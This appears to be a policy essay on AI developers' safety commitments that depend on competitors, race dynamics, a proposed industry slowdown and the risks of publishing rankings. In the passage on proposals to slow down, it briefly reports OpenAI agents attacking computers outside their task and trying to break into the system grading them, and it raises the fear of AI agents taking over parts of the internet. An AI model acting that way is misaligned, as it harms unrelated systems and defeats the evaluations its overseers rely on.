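Some AI companies' safety policies depend on what their rivals do. A company may promise to delay a dangerous model only while it is ahead, or reserve the right to relax a precaution that a competitor has skipped. In autumn 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI called for companies to slow down together, so that being cautious would put each of them at less of a disadvantage.

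### Anthropic's rule

The most detailed rule is in Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose commitments to delay concern "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. METR estimates the recent speed-up at Anthropic at about 2 times, with a range from 1.3 to 3. That range includes values below and above a doubling, so people could disagree about whether the commitments apply yet.

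What Anthropic has to do depends on whether it clearly leads and on how strong its rivals' safety measures are.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while it believes it has a significant lead |
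| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments apply only when there is clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic may continue when it is in doubt. If it thought it had a 70 percent chance of being six months ahead, it could probably delay for two months without falling behind, but the rule would not require it to. The second commitment also depends on every capable competitor having strong safety measures. If each of four competitors independently had an 80 percent chance of having them, the chance that all four did would be 0.8^4, or 41 percent.

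### When capable rivals are careless

Neither commitment to delay applies if several companies are close to a highly capable model and at least one of them has weak safeguards. The industry was probably near this situation in late 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI could say which of the two had the stronger internal model. xAI, which received an F for its safety practices in July, had one of the best released models in August.

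For cases the appendix does not cover, which may include the most dangerous one, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it does not commit to doing so. It promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. If it goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of the risk anyway, it has to report how its models and precautions compare with theirs and how the comparison affected its decision. When that reasoning plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

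Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, careless developers would set the pace and it could no longer do useful safety research. In Gan's model, a catastrophe becomes less likely even if only one laboratory nearly stops, but the laboratories are identical, so the model doesn't capture any harm from a careful one falling behind. Anthropic's argument holds only if it is more careful than its rivals and its research also reduces the danger from their systems. Both may be true, but Anthropic has an incentive to believe them.

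Suppose two close rivals both adopted Appendix A. If neither had shown that its systems were safe, neither would have to delay, and each could truthfully say that the other hadn't shown it either. One could change this by demonstrating strong safety, because the other would then have to match it or delay. With five companies, four would have to demonstrate strong safety before the fifth had to match them or delay. The rule is therefore most useful in a small field whose members can check one another's work.

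### How the promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic's earlier policies also had exceptions for rivals, which GovAI traces back to the 2023 original. Under that version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent precautions. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, reversed the default, which matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing. Anthropic used to start with strict requirements that it could lower if rivals were careless, and it now starts with looser ones that it will raise if rivals are careful or it has a clear lead.

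Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Longer laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and stronger models had appeared by the time the trials ended. Second, governments had done less than the company hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

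GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company would break, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Under the old policy, the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger expensive precautions. But Williams and Freund also think the change makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely and gives other companies an excuse to weaken their promises. They suggest commitments that don't depend on comparisons with rivals, such as a minimum safety staff or budget.

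The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were less forgiving of weakened pledges to pause. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, made a similar complaint about Anthropic. Amodei replied by listing costly choices, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive, but suspects that other considerations forced some of them. Past sacrifices are some evidence that Anthropic would slow down without a binding rule, but they are little evidence of what it would do if it were losing to competitors.

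### Other companies' clauses

OpenAI's clause on rivals works in the opposite direction. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Outsiders can check OpenAI's trigger more easily than Anthropic's, because a release is public while Anthropic's trigger requires a forecast of what competitors will soon develop.

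Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer. The company recommends some precautions for the whole industry because they do little good if only one developer takes them. Its own adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same, but it does not specify how much adoption by others would be enough.

Under Meta's framework of February 2025, the decision to stop developing a model depended indirectly on competitors. Meta would stop if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company could not reduce the risk. A model is less likely to be unique in this way if a competitor has already released one with the same dangerous ability, so a competitor's careless release could take Meta's model out of the strictest category.

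All three approaches have a weakness that is easiest to see with misuse. Suppose two companies' models would each help a terrorist build the same weapon. Fixing one model achieves almost nothing, because the terrorist can use the other. Each company can therefore argue, correctly, that its own model adds very little risk, although fixing both would remove most of the danger. OpenAI's promise to stay ahead of the careless rival limits how far its standards can fall, but only a decision that covers both companies solves this problem.

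### Who decides that a company is ahead

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The policy does not define a "significant lead" in months or index points. The lead a company needs depends on how long the safety work will take and how far off its estimate of its rivals' progress could be. If the work takes two months and the estimate could be off by three, the company can safely delay only if its apparent lead is more than five months.

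Companies also have mixed motives when they describe their position. A company preparing to sell shares wants investors to think it is winning, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, says Anthropic is. But under Appendix A, admitting a clear lead could oblige the company to delay its next model. Anyone checking its judgement should compare what it tells investors with its risk reports.

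Outside evaluators could help judge how far ahead a developer is. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR continuing access like that of employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But an evaluator who works inside one company learns nothing about the others, so evaluators would need access to at least two companies to judge the lead.

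thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has given evaluators everything an employee would see, because both want to protect their trade secrets. There are also questions about independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. It also says that METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Neither tie proves bias, but a regulator choosing who would compare the companies should prefer evaluators that the companies do not pay.

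### When two companies both think they are behind

A company knows its own internal models but has to guess at its rival's. Suppose two companies have these scores on the same capability index:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Best released model | 179 | 178 |
| Best internal model | 186 | 185 |

A is actually one point ahead of B. If each company compares its own internal model with the other's released one, A believes it leads by 8 points and B believes it leads by 6. If both are more careful and allow for hidden progress by assuming that the other's internal model is 10 points better than its released one, A estimates B at 188 and B estimates A at 189, so both believe they are behind. The true difference between each company's internal and released models is 7 points, so both overestimate it by 3 points, which is less than six weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points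 a year.

Neither company then has clear evidence of a lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would not make either of them delay, and both may hurry. If A brings a release forward, B sees a stronger model sooner than it expected and wrongly concludes that A was even further ahead than it had feared. A makes the same mistake about B if B releases early.

A company's decision to slow down also depends on what it thinks it can do for safety from behind. Calvin's list of complaints includes a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". A company that believes this has a reason to speed up when it is behind and to protect its position when it is narrowly ahead. It would feel free to slow down only with a wide lead. Amodei has since taken a milder view, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company can still influence its rivals' safety practices without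 leading, though less powerfully.

An evaluator with access to both companies could correct the mistake without revealing any scores, by telling them only whether either leads by more than, say, three months. In the example, the answer would be no. The 2013 race model suggests that learning that a race is close can be dangerous, but each of these companies already believes it is losing, so the news might calm them. Each would still need some assurance that the other was not about to speed up.

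### Proposals to slow down together

In his September essay, Amodei tried to provide that assurance for the whole industry. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over large parts of the internet.

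Amodei proposed three steps, beginning with the embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but he thinks the extra time is useful with current models. He does not want training to stop altogether.

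Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, quickly supported him. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. It was unclear whether competition authorities would let the companies coordinate, since an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks much like a cartel. The plan therefore includes an exemption from antitrust law, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* explains.

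On September 29, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia or their deputies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the text as making every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", so a signatory cannot use a rival's carelessness as an excuse. But the accord sets no limit on speed, so it gives no company a reason to believe that its rivals will slow down.

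The accord has no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

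Two months later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. OpenAI would use perplexity and other tests to tell when a model had reached a limit. Kaplan's objections to perplexity would apply here, but the design has an advantage over Appendix A because nobody has to work out who is ahead. A developer in fifth place would face the same requirement as the leader when it reached the same level.

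OpenAI argued partly from its own experience. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that in September the company had halted the training and evaluation of its strongest models to improve safety and security, at what it called a "real competitive cost". OpenAI also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. At 29 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 3.3 points. These cases show that companies will sometimes slow down alone, and both companies gave safety or security work, rather than a comfortable lead, as the reason.

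### Whether a slowdown protects the companies on top

Critics point out that the companies asking for a slowdown would benefit from it. The American Conservative argues that heavy regulation would strangle new companies, because only rich ones could afford to comply. The argument is strongest for costs that do not depend on a company's size. An audit costing $20 million is 0.2 percent of a $10 billion budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Legislators could avoid much of this problem by exempting developers whose models are far from the frontier, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

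How a slowdown affects the leading companies depends on its design. Suppose the leader is at 180 on a capability index and a follower is at 170. If a law lets each gain at most 10 points a year, the follower can't catch up as long as the leader gains the full 10. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 185 until safeguards improve, the leader has to stop first and the follower can catch up. Altman and Brockman's limits resemble the ceiling. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, which could preserve the current ranking. A ceiling would better answer the charge of self-interest, but a leader would have less reason to support it.

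Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the leading company decide how fast everyone should go. Support from Altman and Musk weakens the suspicion that the plan serves only Anthropic. It does little to answer the broader complaint, since OpenAI and xAI are also established companies.

### Rivals abroad

The other main objection is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones carried on. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes this argument. Trump rejected the proposal on similar grounds, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back the country's AI development.

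Developers who are ahead can pause for a limited time and stay ahead. If American developers with a six-month lead pause for three months while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead falls to three months. If Chinese developers instead slow to half speed because they have no new American work to copy, it falls to four and a half months. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be much further behind without American examples to follow, which makes the slower case plausible, but nobody has tested it.

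Amodei wants to keep the US lead large with export controls on chips and better protection against theft. The New Indian Express sees a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which, under some conditions, a leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. In the model, the follower stops doing this when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. Giving China evidence of dangerous incidents might then do more for a joint slowdown than export controls would. Chips still affect how quickly a follower can sprint, so the result supports doing both rather than dropping the controls.

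Limits on AI progress are harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons were. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre that is training a new model looks the same as one that is answering users' questions. A treaty limiting the rate of AI progress would need inspectors inside the buildings or reliable records from the chips. Without them, each government would have to guess whether the other was cheating, and they would face the same problem as two companies that both believe they are behind.

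### What publishing a ranking does to the companies on it

A published ranking can improve behaviour by affecting a company's reputation. Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A safety ranking could have the same effect by making good practices easier for recruits and customers to see.

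This is weak evidence because it is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence. thezvi also suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. The mechanism is still believable because the leading developers compete for few researchers. It would work less well on a company that recruits people who do not care about safety grades.

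Rankings also change what companies disclose. The sociologists Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland found that some American law schools moved students with low test scores into part-time programmes that the main ranking did not count. An AI company could similarly submit only its safest model for a test, or answer only the survey questions that make it look good. thezvi worries that xAI or Meta could easily write a risk report that met a legal requirement without revealing much. He adds that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate one that it treats as its real policy.

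The companies or countries in a ranking may also pressure the people who produce it. The World Bank ended its business regulation index in 2021 after an outside investigation found that staff, under pressure from the bank's leaders, had changed China's data in the 2018 edition, which raised the country's rank from 85th to 78th. An index of AI developers that depends on those developers' money or cooperation is vulnerable in the same way. Publishing the index's data and the rules for changing them would make such interference easier to detect.

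Publishing a safety ranking could improve safety, while publishing a capability ranking could reduce it, because developers alarmed at falling behind will try to catch up. A company that drops in a safety ranking can recover by becoming safer, or by only appearing safer. If it drops in a capability ranking, it can recover by moving faster, and testing is one of the few things it can shorten immediately. Including a margin of error in the capability ranking, and grouping developers that are too close to separate, would at least avoid causing alarm over differences that may not exist.

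### Checking a claim that a developer is ahead

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities an AI leader is ahead in, by how much and for how long. These questions are a good start for judging any claim that a company or country is ahead, but decisions about slowing down require a few more.

- **What is it ahead in?** A lead in general tests may not extend to the ability that makes a system dangerous or decisive.
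- **Which systems does the claim compare, and on what date?** Comparing one developer's internal model with another's released one will usually flatter the first.
- **How many months is the lead, and how large is the possible error?** If the error is larger than the lead, the order is unknown.
- **How much of the lead would remain after a slowdown?** The answer depends on whether the rivals would continue at full speed.
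- **Who is making the claim, and what do they gain from it?** A company may want to look strong to investors and weak to a regulator.
- **Where do the rivals think they stand?** They will act on their own estimates, even if those are wrong.
- **Would the decision change if the claim were false?** If a system is too dangerous to release, its developer's rank does not make it safer.
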